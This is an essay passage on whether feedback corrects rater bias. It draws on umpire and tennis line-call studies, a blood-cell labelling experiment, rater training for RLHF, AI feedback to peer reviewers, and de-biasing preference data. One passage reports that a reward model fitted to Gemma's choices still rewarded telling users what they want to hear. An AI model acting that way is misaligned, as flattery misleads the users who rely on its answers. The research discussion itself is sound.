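In baseball, a pitcher throws the ball towards a batter, who can swing or let it pass. If the batter doesn't swing, the umpire behind the catcher decides whether the ball went through the strike zone, an imaginary box above home plate that reaches roughly from the batter's knees to chest. A pitch through the zone is a strike, and three strikes put the batter out. A pitch outside it is a "ball", and four balls let the batter advance to first base.

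An umpire's call on a pitch is a rating with two possible values, ball or strike. The ball spends about a hundredth of a second above the plate, and an umpire may make more than 5,000 of these calls in a season. *Umpire Analytics* (Mills, 2017) quotes the rulebook, which made such judgement calls final. Cameras that measured each pitch changed no results at first, but they gave the league a corrected rating for every call. In 2009, the league and the umpires' union agreed on performance incentives based on the cameras' measurements.

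Machine checking of umpires' calls is close to the proposed feedback loop, and umpires have stronger incentives than most raters of AI outputs. The corrections are also far more reliable than an AI's opinion of an essay or a chatbot's answer, so if a bias persists, bad corrections are unlikely to be the reason.

### Better calls, same home advantage

Flannagan, Mills and Goldstone (2024), in *The psychophysics of home plate umpire calls*, analysed 3,001,019 calls by 121 umpires from 2008 to 2015. Their model separates where an umpire draws the edge of the zone from how sharply he applies it:

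P(strike) = 1 / (1 + e^(β(d − α)))

Here d is the pitch's distance from the centre of the umpire's zone, and α is the distance at which he is equally likely to call a strike or a ball. The consistency parameter, β, determines how quickly his calls change from strikes to balls around α. An umpire with an infinite β would always make the same call on pitches at the same distance. The researchers define distance so that the zone can have rounded or square corners, and they let its size, shape and position vary with the game situation. A bias is a difference in the zone between two situations when everything else is equal.

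Over the eight seasons, the zone umpires called moved towards the one in the rulebook. Its width shrank from about 24 inches to 22.8 (home plate is 17 inches wide), and its bottom edge moved down. Those widths are from the study's results, but its discussion section gives a larger change of about 2.5 inches. Consistency rose by roughly a third. For an umpire with an initial consistency (β) of 8.5, measured with distances in feet, that would cut the chance of a strike call on a pitch one inch outside his own edge from 33% to 28%.

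Throughout this period, home pitchers got a zone about 0.2 inches wider than visiting pitchers. If the extra width is split evenly between the two sides, a pitch with a 50% chance of being called a strike for a visiting pitcher has about a 52% chance for a home pitcher. Greater consistency doesn't reduce this advantage, because when pitches are evenly spread around the edge, the number of extra strikes depends on how far the edge has moved.

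*Umpire home bias in Major League Baseball* (2024) finds that umpires also favoured home batters in later data, from the 2010–2019 seasons. It reports that differences between umpires, players and stadiums do not fully explain the result.

### Why the corrections left it in place

Flannagan and colleagues conclude that accuracy and bias are separate, and that a league wanting to reduce a bias needs incentives aimed at that bias. The small size of the home advantage supports this. An umpire who eliminated the 0.2-inch difference would barely improve his overall accuracy, so a grade based on accuracy gives him little reason to try.

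He would also struggle to find the bias in his own record. He learns from a correction that he missed a pitch, but not whether he would have called it differently for the other team. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 52.4% with a standard statistical test, he would need about 6,800 borderline pitches in each team category, home and visiting. That is more than a season's calls in each category, and most calls aren't close. Outcome feedback has this weakness, as described earlier, and a rater of AI answers who sees only corrected scores would face it too.

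Umpires can change their strike zone when the league tells them what it wants. In 2001, the league asked for more strikes, and Flannagan and colleagues note that the strike rate suddenly rose, even though umpires did not yet receive the individual feedback introduced later. Nobody has shown that a similar instruction about favoring home teams would work, but the basketball referees discussed earlier also seem to have changed after publicity about a specific bias.

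Every major-league umpire came under the new system, so there was no comparison group, and some of the improvement could have had other causes. The arrival of better umpires can't be the whole explanation, because individual umpires also improved over time. Younger umpires improved faster. By the study's estimates, a 30-year-old umpire with a starting consistency of 8.5 would improve by 47% over ten years, and a 60-year-old with the same starting consistency would improve by 25%. Older umpires may learn more slowly or have more habits to unlearn, but the data can't separate these explanations.

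### When a bias helps the umpire get calls right

Umpires also change their strike zone with the count, the number of balls and strikes the batter already has. They call a larger zone when the count favours the batter and a smaller one when it favours the pitcher. Between 2008 and 2015, the bias at three balls and two strikes disappeared and some of the effects on the zone's width shrank moderately, but most of the count biases stayed about the same.

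One explanation is that umpires don't want to decide a batter's turn with a doubtful call. Another, which Flannagan and colleagues attribute to later work by Etan Green and David Daniels, is that using the count makes calls more accurate. Suppose an umpire can't tell whether a pitch touched the zone, but 60% of such pitches at three balls and no strikes are strikes. If he always calls a strike, he is right 60% of the time, compared with 50% if he ignores the count and guesses at random. The pitcher still gets a more generous zone than he would at another count.

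An incentive for accuracy may therefore preserve this kind of bias, and it could do so in a rater of AI outputs too. If longer answers are usually better in the material she rates, favoring the longer answer when she is unsure will improve her score against the answer key. Her accuracy on ordinary work won't reveal the bias, but testing her on the pairs of padded and concise answers described earlier would.

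Monitoring may have affected racial bias differently, but the evidence is disputed. In 2011, Christopher Parsons and colleagues reported that umpires favoured pitchers of their own race, and argued that the bias disappeared when the league monitored the umpires. If so, monitoring might work on a bias that people would be ashamed of but not on a less embarrassing one. However, two later analyses found no robust racial bias in umpires' calls, so nobody can credit monitoring with removing it. Flannagan and colleagues did not test for racial bias, and one of them, Brian Mills, had worked on one of those two analyses.

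### How fear of being overruled changed tennis calls

In 2006, professional tennis began to let players challenge line calls. After a challenge, Hawk-Eye, a camera system with a reported average error of 3.6 mm, reconstructed where the ball had landed and showed the result on a stadium screen. The officials made their calls without seeing Hawk-Eye's result, but they knew that a challenge could publicly reverse them.

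*Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2026) compared 109 men's matches without Hawk-Eye review and 589 with it. Some tournaments recorded ball positions with Hawk-Eye before players could use it to challenge calls, so the researchers could apply the same standard to both groups. They reconstructed the officials' original calls from the ball positions, the outcomes of points and the records of challenges, and checked their method against video.

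| Balls landing | Change in error rate with review (points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Out, within 20 mm of the line | +8.6 | 3.4 |
| In, within 20 mm of the line | −4.1 | 3.4 |
| Serves within 20 mm, in or out | +7.3 | 2.1 |
| Other shots within 20 mm, in or out | −3.1 | 3.2 |
| All shots within 100 mm | −1.1 | 0.8 |

Officials called "in" more often on the closest balls, so they made more mistakes on balls that were out and fewer on balls that were in. Errors rose most on close serves, by about 23% relative to the rate without review. An earlier version of the study reported fewer errors overall, but the 1.1-point fall in the 2026 version is small enough to be chance. There is no sign that officials became careless because the machine would catch their mistakes.

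The tournaments did not adopt review at random. When the researchers compared only tournaments observed both with and without it, the contrast between balls just outside and just inside the line kept the same direction but fell from 14.5 to 10.2 points and was no longer statistically significant. A leading official told them that nobody had instructed umpires to call more balls in.

Officials might lean that way because of the rules. When Hawk-Eye reverses an "in" call during a rally, the ball was out and the point is over. When it reverses an "out" call, play has already stopped, and the chair umpire must decide whether to award the point or replay it. The players can then dispute that decision too.

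A simple calculation shows how this affects an official who isn't sure. Let p be the probability that the ball was in, and let the two costs be what each mistake costs the official in embarrassment and trouble. Calling the ball in is the less costly choice when

p > cost of a wrong "in" / (cost of a wrong "in" + cost of a wrong "out")

If both mistakes are equally unpleasant for the umpire, the threshold for calling a ball in is a 50% chance that it was in. If a wrong "out" is 1.5 times as unpleasant as a wrong "in", the threshold falls to 40%. The umpire will then call a ball in when there is only a 45% chance that it was, even though they see the ball no better or worse than before.

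Among balls within 100 mm of the line, challenges corrected 33.8% of wrong "in" calls but 21.6% of wrong "out" calls, so officials weren't simply avoiding the mistake that players caught more often. This fits the idea that the kind of reversal mattered to them, although the study can't measure embarrassment or rule out every other explanation.

Within a match, officials also became more likely to call close balls in after one of their "out" calls was reversed, and less likely to after an "in" call was reversed. The first effect was larger. Officials could make either change without seeing the ball any better, because they can avoid repeating one kind of mistake by accepting more of the other kind.

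Whether the new pattern of calls is better depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Before review, wrong "out" calls made up 8.3% of calls within 100 mm of the line, and wrong "in" calls 5.6%. With review, each made up just over 6% of officials' initial calls, so the two kinds of mistake were more balanced. If both are equally harmful and corrections have no downside, Almog and colleagues calculate that the officials' response makes review about 32% more valuable than if they had called as before. If a wrong "in" is more than about four times as harmful as a wrong "out", the response makes review less valuable.

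Raters of AI outputs could respond to feedback in the same way. If a developer reprimands them for approving false answers but not for rejecting true ones, they may learn to reject whatever they can't verify. They would then approve fewer false answers, and a developer who counts only those errors would think their judgment had improved.

### The baseball challenge system of 2026

American baseball adopted a similar arrangement in 2026. A batter, pitcher or catcher can challenge a call by tapping his helmet, and an automated system shows the pitch's position and gives the final ruling. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when the system upholds the umpire's call. The correction can be very public. In a game between Boston and Cincinnati, players challenged eight of one umpire's calls and the system reversed six, according to Front Office Sports (2026).

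Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic*, analysed about 4.1 million called pitches from 2015 to 24 August 2026. Players made 8,447 challenges in 2026 up to that date, and the system upheld slightly fewer than half. To see whether 2026 was unusual, the researchers measured every season's calls against the same zone and compared 2026 with the 2015–2025 trend extended by a year.

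As in tennis, much of the change was in where officials set the boundary between one call and the other. The edge of the called zone moved inward by more than the trend predicted, especially at the bottom and on the side away from the batter. Consistency stayed close to its trend. Among close fastballs of the most common type, umpires called strikes on 41.9% of pitches outside the reference zone from 2015 to 2025, and on 25.0% in 2026. The share of these fastballs inside the zone that were called balls hardly changed, from 15.3% to 15.4%. For changeups, a slower pitch, the share of pitches inside the zone called balls rose from 13.3% to 18.1%.

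The improvement can't all be attributed to the challenge system, because the league also redefined the strike zone in 2026. The zone's top and bottom used to depend on the batter's stance, but are now set at 53.5% and 27% of the batter's measured height. Some calls from earlier seasons count as errors in this comparison only because they are judged by the new zone, which did not yet apply. The league had also tightened the margin for error in its grading of umpires in 2025, and a delayed response to that change could look like an effect of the challenges. Lee and colleagues adjust for differences between the zones, but all umpires faced the new zone and the challenge system at once, so the data can't separate the effects of the two.

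Biases changed unevenly. Umpires still called their largest strike zone at three balls and no strikes and their smallest at no balls and two strikes. Because the edges of the called zone generally moved inward, the smallest zone could end up even further from the reference.

Umpires' favouritism towards star players shrank in 2026, most clearly for batters. In earlier seasons, umpires had generally called a smaller zone for batters with several All-Star selections, which helped those batters, and a larger one for star pitchers. Challenges may have discouraged this favouritism, but the new rule could also have contributed, because a zone based on measured height leaves less room for interpretation than one based on stance. In that case, some of the improvement that a developer might attribute to feedback would be due to the clearer standard.

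### What an umpire keeps from a correction

Lee and colleagues also followed umpires after individual reversals. When the system changed a ball to a strike, the umpire's zone tended to expand at the same edge, compared with after a challenge that upheld the call. When it changed a strike to a ball, the zone tended to shrink, though that result was not statistically significant. Neither change was detectable by the start of the umpire's next game, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a small lasting effect. Because players don't choose their challenges at random, the comparison also may not isolate the effect of a reversal.

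If the pattern is right, a reversal works more like a reminder than a lasting lesson, so a developer should test raters without AI help at the start of their next session.

Umpires also receive a distorted sample of their mistakes, because players decide which calls the machine reviews. When a call was wrong by one to three inches and a team could challenge it, batters did so about 19% to 30% of the time and the fielding team about 31% to 65%. An umpire therefore hears about a larger share of the strikes he missed than of the balls he wrongly called strikes. Almog and colleagues cite work by Constantine Michopoulos and colleagues that suggests unequal pressure from challenges can shift an umpire's threshold during a game. People who rate AI answers could face the same distortion if they were corrected only on answers that a user had complained about.

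### Replacing the call in South Korea

In 2024, South Korea's professional baseball league became the first professional league to automate ball and strike calls, according to *Analyzing the Impact of the Automatic Ball-Strike System in Professional Baseball* (2024). The machine replaced the umpire in ruling on every pitch that needed a call.

Jimin Song, Ji Hyuk Kang and Richard Paulsen found that the league's best-known hitters walked less, struck out more and reached base less often in 2024 than in the previous year, according to Popular Science. Song said that umpires may previously have favoured prominent batters. The drop is indirect evidence of that, since famous hitters can also decline with age or after an unusually good season, and the machine's strike zone may have differed from the one umpires used to call.

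Automation can remove an umpire's favouritism from the calls without changing the umpire. Song and colleagues' result does not show whether the same umpires would treat famous hitters more fairly if they made the calls again. The University of Michigan Alumni Association's *Batter Up, Bias Down* (2026) suggests that the findings could also matter for hiring and promotion, although a camera cannot check those decisions.

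## Does feedback improve people who label data for AI systems?

People who label data for AI systems often learn within seconds whether they were right, because labelling platforms mix in items with known answers. In a field experiment with images of blood cells, the choice of these items changed which mistakes people made on the other images, but it may not have made them better at telling the cells apart. Other researchers have trained people to express preferences in the form that an RLHF algorithm expects, and have sent AI-written feedback to thousands of peer reviewers. A limited search found no experiment that tested the whole proposed feedback loop on ratings of AI outputs.

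### Why people overlook rare cases

When something is rare, people looking for it say "no" more readily and miss more real cases. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect and have documented it in radiology and airport baggage screening. When the thing is common, people report it too often. Everyone who labels the same set of images sees the same proportion of real cases, so they tend to err in the same direction, which makes this a shared bias.

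Epping and colleagues illustrate the problem with data from an earlier experiment, in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or non-cancerous. When one image in ten showed a cancerous cell, students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells, even though the researchers had told them the proportion beforehand. Majority votes of seven students missed even more of them.

Raters of AI outputs may have the same weakness when they check for rare faults. If a chatbot invents a fact in one answer out of fifty, a rater who has just read thirty accurate answers may be slow to suspect the next one. The bias could grow as models improve and errors become rarer, although the evidence so far comes from images rather than text.

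### Changing the mix of feedback

The field experiment took place on DiagnosUs, an app where people compete for small cash prizes by labelling medical images. (Two of the researchers list Centaur Labs, the company that runs the app, as an affiliation.) Two-thirds of the images people saw were ones the team wanted labelled. In these images, 20% of the cells were cancerous, and nobody got feedback on them. The other third were gold-standard images, and the app showed the right answer after each one.

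For about half of the 290 participants, 20% of the gold-standard images were cancerous too, and for the rest, 50% were. The researchers also had some participants answer yes or no and others give a probability with a slider. This made four groups of 67 to 75 people, and each user could enter only the contests for their randomly assigned group.

When the feedback matched the real proportion of cancerous cells, participants missed 35–40% of the cancerous cells and raised false alarms on 10–15% of the others. When half of the feedback images were cancerous, misses fell and false alarms rose, so the two kinds of error were much more evenly balanced. Both changes appeared on images without feedback, so participants were not just copying the answers they had seen.

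Balanced feedback offset people's tendency to overlook rare cases by giving them the impression that cancer was more common than it was, not by making them aware of a bias. The prizes added to this because they depended only on the gold-standard images. Half of those were cancerous, so people who wanted to score well had a reason to say "yes" more often. Both influences may disappear when the feedback stops, but the experiment had no later round without feedback to test this. It also had no group that never got feedback, so it measured the effect of the mix of images and not the effect of feedback itself.

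Balanced feedback, like a general warning about bias, also goes to people who don't need it. It might only lead a labeller who already caught most of the cancerous cells to raise more false alarms.

### Better judgement or a lower threshold?

Fewer misses and more false alarms are what one would expect if people had simply become readier to say "cancerous". To distinguish this from a real improvement, psychologists use a measure called d′ ("d-prime"):

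d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of cancerous cells that a person catches, and z converts a percentage into standard deviations on a normal curve. A person's d′ rises if they learn to tell the cells apart, but stays the same if they only lower their threshold for saying "yes", which produces more hits and more false alarms.

Epping and colleagues do not report d′, but a rough calculation shows why it matters. The middle of the ranges above, 37.5% misses and 12.5% false alarms, gives a d′ of about 1.5. If balanced feedback moved only the threshold until the two error rates were equal, each would be about 23%. Per 100 images, of which 20 are cancerous, the errors would be:

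| | Missed cancerous cells | False alarms | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback matches the real proportion | 7.5 | 10 | 17.5 |
| Balanced feedback, if only the threshold moves | 4.6 | 18.5 | 23.1 |

People would then make more mistakes in total, with about three extra false alarms for each additional cancerous cell they caught. That may be worthwhile in medicine, where a missed cancer is dangerous, but it would be worse for a developer who just wants as many correct labels as possible.

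Some of the change could still be real learning. Over 200 images, a person with balanced feedback would see the right answer for about 33 cancerous cells, compared with 13 for a person whose feedback matched the real proportion. Those extra examples could have taught people what the rare cells look like. The reported error rates can't show how much of the change came from learning.

### Correcting the labels afterwards

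The researchers also tried leaving the people as they were and correcting their answers. They fitted the recalibration formula described earlier to each person's answers on the gold-standard images, and then to averages of nine people's answers. These are the results from the groups whose feedback matched the real proportion:

| Labels | Missed cancerous cells | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One person, uncorrected | 35–40% | 10–15% |
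| One person, recalibrated | about 60% | about 3% |
| Nine people, yes or no | 28% | under 3% |
| Nine people, each recalibrated | about 55% | under 3% |
| Nine people, each recalibrated, then the average too | about 9% | about 3% |

Recalibrating individuals made misses much more common, which can happen even when the formula works. Suppose a cell has a feature that is three times as common among cancerous cells as among others. If 20% of cells are cancerous, the odds of cancer are 1 to 4 before seeing the feature and 3 to 4 after, a probability of 43%. A perfectly calibrated person would say 43%, which counts as "not cancerous" because it is below 50%. When cancer is rare and the evidence is weak, calibrated probabilities therefore lead to many misses, but fewer mistakes overall. Recalibration reduced total mistakes from roughly 17.5 to about 14 per 100 images.

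Averaging creates a different problem. If nine people each notice somewhat different evidence and each say 43%, their average is still 43%, even though their combined evidence is much stronger than any one person's. In an example that Epping and colleagues plot, about 75% of the images with an average between 29% and 43% were cancerous. Recalibrating the average moved many of these images above 50%, and misses fell to about 9%.

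This second correction can't have improved anyone's ability to distinguish the cells, because the formula keeps the images in the same order. The averages had already separated most cancerous cells from the others, but the 50% cut-off was in the wrong place. Moving the cut-off may therefore be enough when the underlying judgements are good, and a formula can do that without involving the labellers.

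Asking for probabilities helped even without recalibration. If four people are 90% sure that a cell is cancerous and five put the chance at 40%, a vote goes 5 to 4 against cancer, but the average probability is 62%. In the groups with matching feedback, averaging probabilities missed far fewer cancerous cells than averaging yes-or-no answers.

The team then trained image-recognition networks on each version of the labels and tested them on images not used in training. The networks largely reproduced the labellers' pattern of errors. Those trained on yes-or-no labels from people with matching feedback missed 24% of cancerous cells, compared with 28% in the labels themselves. Among the networks trained on labels from the matching-feedback groups, those trained on twice-corrected labels missed the fewest cancerous cells. But all the networks' probabilities were less reliable than the labels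 they had learned from, so the networks still needed checking even when the labels were better.

Epping and colleagues recommend keeping two sets of gold-standard items. The set used for feedback should have whatever mix best offsets the bias, and the set used to measure performance should have the same mix as the real work. Otherwise, a platform would judge its labellers on a mix that it had deliberately skewed.

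### Training people to fit the algorithm

Unlike blood cell labels, preferences often have no right answer, but an RLHF algorithm still relies on an assumption about how people form them. If people choose in some other way, the algorithm will interpret their choices incorrectly. Researchers usually look for a more realistic assumption. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) instead tried changing how people choose.

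Their participants compared short clips of a vehicle moving around a grid. The vehicle lost 1 point for each move and gained 1 for each coin and 50 for reaching the destination. The researchers considered two main assumptions about which clip people prefer. "Partial return" assumes they prefer the clip with more points, while "regret" assumes they prefer the one that loses less compared with the best possible moves.

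Suppose the vehicle starts six moves from its destination, and each clip shows three moves. In one clip, the vehicle drives away from the destination and collects two coins, for a score of −1. In the other, it drives straight towards the destination and scores −3. The first clip has the higher partial return. But the detour leaves the vehicle nine moves from the destination, so it can finish with at most 40 points, compared with 44 on the direct route. The detour therefore has a regret of 4, and the direct route has none.

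Under the Bradley–Terry formula, these gaps predict that 88% of people will choose the coins if they judge by partial return, and that 98% will choose the direct route if they judge by regret. When people choose the direct route, an algorithm that assumes partial return might wrongly infer that they dislike coins.

All the participants learned the scoring rules before they compared any clips. The researchers then tried three ways of moving their choices towards one assumption or the other, each with a control group:

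- They displayed each clip's partial return or regret beside it, without telling people to use the number.
- They taught people to calculate one of the two quantities and choose by it, with practice and feedback.
- They changed the question from "Which path do you prefer?" to one about "better immediate outcomes" or "better decision-making".

| Method | People per group | Choices closer to partial return? | Choices closer to regret? |
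|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the numbers | 39–43 | Yes (p < .01) | Yes (p < .01) |
| Training | 10 | Yes (p < .01) | Yes (p < .01) |
| Training, then a different game | 10 | Yes (p < .01) | No clear change |
| Changing the question | 9 | Yes (p < .05) | Slightly, not significant |

Displaying the numbers worked for both assumptions, but it is only a proof of concept. To calculate the numbers, a developer would already need to know what people value, which is what RLHF is supposed to find out. Training and rewording don't require that knowledge.

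The test using a different game, in which a spaceship had to reach Earth, is the most informative for the feedback proposal because it shows whether people apply what they have learned to something new. People trained on partial return did, but people trained on regret did not. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret and then learning another game tired people out, and participants in that group reported more trouble concentrating. The control group's choices also already matched regret fairly closely, which left less room for improvement.

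Rewording the question had small and sometimes unintended effects. In a version of the game with tunnels that moved the vehicle to random places, a question meant to steer people towards a third assumption moved them significantly towards regret instead.

The samples are very small. The p-values also probably make the results look more certain than they are, because the tests compare individual choices and each trained person made about 50 of them. The researchers replaced participants who misunderstood the task or paid too little attention, so the results apply to people who could follow the instructions.

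Making people's choices fit the assumption didn't always help the algorithm. People trained on partial return made choices that fitted that assumption much better than the control group's did, but the algorithm learned a worse reward function from them. Checking only whether raters followed their training would have missed this. The researchers attribute the worse result to a weakness of partial return, which is that several different reward functions can fit the same data equally well.

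### Did people's preferences change, or only their answers?

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that they don't change what people value, only how people translate those values into choices. This is a reasonable description of their experiments, because the researchers assigned points to coins, moves and destinations, and nobody had a personal stake in those values. A person who switches from the coins to the direct route can still agree that a coin is worth 1 point.

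The claim is harder to defend for AI outputs, where no one gives the rater a list of points. Suppose a developer trains raters to ignore warmth when they compare answers to a person in distress. Some raters may still value warmth but leave it out of their ratings, while others may come to think that it doesn't matter. Both groups would give the same ratings, so the developer couldn't tell them apart from the ratings alone. If Ghafouri and colleagues are right that raters don't always already have a stable preference, the training may even create the preference it is meant to reveal.

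Untrained raters do not necessarily express only their own preferences either. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people who believed their answers would teach an AI sometimes overrode their own judgement to instil norms they thought it should have.

It matters whether the developer tells raters what it wants to measure. If it asks "Which answer contains fewer false statements?", raters know the standard and can apply it even when they prefer the other answer. A developer that instead trained raters to see its standard as their own "unbiased" preference would hide its choice of standard from them and from anyone who later uses the data.

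### AI feedback to peer reviewers

The largest trial of AI feedback on human evaluations was in scientific peer review. Reviewers read a long technical text, score it and explain their scores, which is similar to rating a long AI-written answer. In late 2024, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine-learning conference, randomly selected about half of its 44,831 reviews for AI feedback.

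*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, which used several copies of the language model Claude Sonnet 3.5. It read each submitted paper and its review, but not the reviewer's scores. About an hour after a reviewer submitted a review, the system could send them private comments on vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. Reviewers could ignore the comments.

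Reviewers revised 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% of those in the control group. This comparison may slightly exaggerate the effect, because the system gave no feedback on reviews that it rated as good enough already. Reviewers still revised at least 22.4% of all the reviews selected for feedback. Revised reviews grew by 80 words on average.

Two AI researchers compared 100 of the revised reviews with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revision 89% of the time. Thakkar and colleagues had chosen reviews whose writers had adopted most of the suggestions, so this figure doesn't describe the average revision. Length may also have influenced the two researchers' preferences. Thakkar and colleagues cite a study in which length strongly biased people's judgments of review quality.

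The scores hardly changed. Before the paper's authors replied, 8.1% of reviewers in the feedback group changed at least one score, compared with 7.5% in the control group, and the average change did not differ between the groups. The acceptance rate was 32.3% for papers with at least one review selected for feedback and 30.8% for papers with none, but this difference was not statistically significant.

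This shows that people can improve their explanation of a rating without reconsidering the rating. One reviewer surveyed in *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) described the revision as "Some language changes, but not my decisions". Feedback might still be able to correct biased scores, which this system wasn't designed to do. If an AI developer asks raters to justify their scores, feedback might produce more convincing justifications for the same biased scores. That wouldn't improve a conventional reward model, which learns from the choices or scores.

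Of the 51 reviewers in that survey, 78.4% said they had intended to revise their reviews and 56.9% said they had done so. The share who said they had revised is about twice the rate in the trial, so the people who answered the survey were probably unusually receptive or recalled revising more than they had. More experienced reviewers were less likely to revise. They may have needed less help, or been less willing to accept it, as some experienced language examiners seemed to be.

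Thakkar and colleagues don't report whether reviewers who received feedback later wrote better reviews without it. The conference assigned feedback by paper and review rather than by person, so a reviewer with several papers could have received comments on one review and none on another. If reviewers applied what they learned to their other reviews, the control group's reviews would have improved too, making the measured effect smaller.

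### Correct the raters or correct their data?

Correcting the data doesn't require raters to admit to a bias, learn a new habit or resist copying the AI. The developer also keeps the original ratings and can undo a correction that turns out to be wrong. Once feedback has changed the raters, nobody can recover the ratings they would have given without it.

Two methods from September 2026 apply the correction while the model is training. *BA-DPO* (2026) modifies direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on people's choices without a separate reward model, to try to remove a bias that the annotators share. Its experiments include data to which the researchers added a bias, so they know exactly how much the method should remove, and real annotators' choices, which may favour length or formatting.

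*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) uses a reward model that scores an answer on a list of behaviours and gives each behaviour a weight. The developer can forbid positive weights for undesirable behaviours. If people's choices imply a weight of 0.3 for flattery, for example, the constraint would lower it to zero or less.

The same work gives a reason to be wary of showing raters an AI's judgments. The researchers had Gemma, a language model from Google, choose between answers using written principles that discourage telling users what they want to hear. The reward model fitted to Gemma's choices still gave this behaviour a positive weight. If raters had received those choices as corrections, they might have learned to reward the behaviour too.

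As described earlier, correcting the data requires someone to specify the bias in advance, and one adjustment per rater won't fit every rating. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes catching intermittent errors by auditing labels for distortions that arise when a rater's state changes during the work.

A formula that corrects ratings can't add information the rater never supplied. If a rater gives an answer a 7 because she overlooked an invented fact, the formula can't detect the oversight from the score. Feedback that teaches her to check facts could make her later ratings more informative. The correction that worked best on the blood cells also needed known answers, stated probabilities and nine judgements per image. Many RLHF datasets have only one person's choice between two answers, so there is much less to recalibrate.

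So it makes most sense to give feedback on errors of attention and knowledge, and to correct the data when ratings consistently lean in one direction. There is little evidence on how well ordinary annotators respond to either kind of feedback. Gautam and Srinath recommend regular feedback along with training and discussions, and they doubt that qualification tests and financial incentives are enough. But their paper is a review and doesn't test these measures.

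### The missing experiment

A direct test of the proposal would run the whole loop on ratings of AI outputs, end with an unaided test, and train one model on the ratings from before the feedback and another on those from after it. A limited search of preprints posted since June 2025 found no such experiment. The three main studies in this section each cover part of it:

| | Epping and colleagues | Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues | Thakkar and colleagues |
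|---|---|---|---|
| What people judged | Blood cells | Paths in a simple game | Scientific papers |
| What the feedback contained | Right answers | Training in a way of choosing | AI comments on wording and content |
| New items without feedback in view | Yes, between items with feedback | Yes, including a different game | Not reported |
| Test on a later day | No | No | Not reported |
| Model trained on the results | Yes | Yes | No |

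Epping and colleagues come closest to testing the proposal, because they measured how feedback affected both the labellers' answers and the errors of a network trained on those answers. But their participants learned the right answers from known labels, not from an AI that might be wrong. None of the three studies showed people a measured bias in their own earlier ratings, which is the central step in the proposal.

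## When do raters learn from a correction, and when do they only copy it?

A rater who adopts the AI's corrected score may have learned from it or only copied it. The difference shows when the AI is wrong or absent, because a rater who only copies will repeat its mistakes and will have no score to copy without it. In recent experiments, people who saw an AI's verdict improved mainly where the verdict was right, and most kept little of the improvement when they worked alone.

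### How much weight to give the AI

Psychologists who study advice measure its influence with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

If the rater starts at 8, sees the AI's rating of 5 and settles on 7, the weight is (7 − 8) / (5 − 8) = 0.33, so she has moved a third of the way to the AI's rating. A weight of 0 means she ignored the AI, and 1 means she adopted its number. The formula requires an initial rating, so a developer who shows the AI's number first can't use it.

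Raters who anchor on the AI's number give it too much weight. In studies of advice, people have often done the opposite, staying closer to their own first estimate than accuracy would justify. One common explanation is that they know the reasons for their own view but not the adviser's.

How far a rater should move depends on who is more accurate. If her errors and the AI's are independent and neither leans in one direction, the best compromise gives the AI this weight:

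best weight = rater's error variance / (rater's error variance + AI's error variance)

If the rater and the AI are equally accurate, the best weight to give the AI's rating is 0.5. If the AI's typical error is half the size of the rater's, the best weight is 0.8. The rater who moved a third of the way toward the AI's rating moved too little in either case. But no weighting will remove a bias that she and the AI share.

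*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found related mistakes among professional radiologists. AI predictions did not improve their performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information. A radiologist and an AI that examine the same scan share much of their evidence, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their information were independent.

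The weight a rater gives to corrections doesn't by itself show whether she is thinking about them. A developer could learn more by including gold-standard items with some deliberately wrong corrections and comparing how far the rater moves towards the right and wrong ones. A rater who moves 80% of the way towards right corrections but only 10% towards wrong ones is checking them, while one who moves 60% of the way towards both is copying them, even though she doesn't adopt them in full.

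### Judging before or after the verdict

The order of events affects how strongly an AI's verdict anchors people. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, gave 150 people in Spain three criminal cases with witness statements that pointed to guilt or innocence. A fictitious AI rated the probability of guilt as high or low, and on the third case it contradicted the witnesses. Everyone judged each case twice, once with the AI's verdict on the screen and once without, but half judged alone first and half saw the AI first. These are the shares who judged the third case correctly:

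| Order | Verdict not on screen | Verdict on screen |
|---|---|---|
| Judged alone, then saw the AI's verdict | 66.2% | 43.2% |
| Saw the AI's verdict, then judged alone | 36.8% | 34.2% |

The wrong verdict influenced people even after it had left the screen. Those who had already seen it did much worse on their own than those who judged before seeing it. Judging first protected only the first judgement, because that group's accuracy fell once they saw the wrong verdict, and the remaining difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

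Only 25 of the 150 participants adopted the AI's wrong verdict outright, so the University of New Hampshire overstates the result when it describes people as usually agreeing blindly with the system. More often, participants chose the middle of the scale, which offered a high, medium or low probability of guilt. By subtraction, about 45% chose "medium" when shown the wrong verdict. A developer who counted only full agreement with the AI would miss this partial copying.

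A second experiment with 260 people and nine cases used a scale from 0 to 100 for the judgements made without the AI on screen. Where the witnesses pointed to innocence and the AI to guilt, the average rating for probability of guilt was 18 among people who had not yet seen the AI's verdict and 28 among those who had. Where the witnesses pointed to guilt, the averages were 80 and 71. Seeing the wrong verdict moved the average about 10 points towards it, but both groups' averages stayed on the correct side of 50.

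Seeing the AI's verdict first can also help when the verdict is right. In the first experiment, 63.2% of the people who saw the verdict first were correct on both of the cases the AI got right, compared with 35.1% of those who judged first. In the larger experiment, the two groups did not differ significantly on cases the AI got right.

The proposed loop already asks raters to judge first. That order is better for developers who want independent data, as long as they keep the first ratings. Agudo and colleagues suggest that a third party should settle disagreements between the person and the AI.

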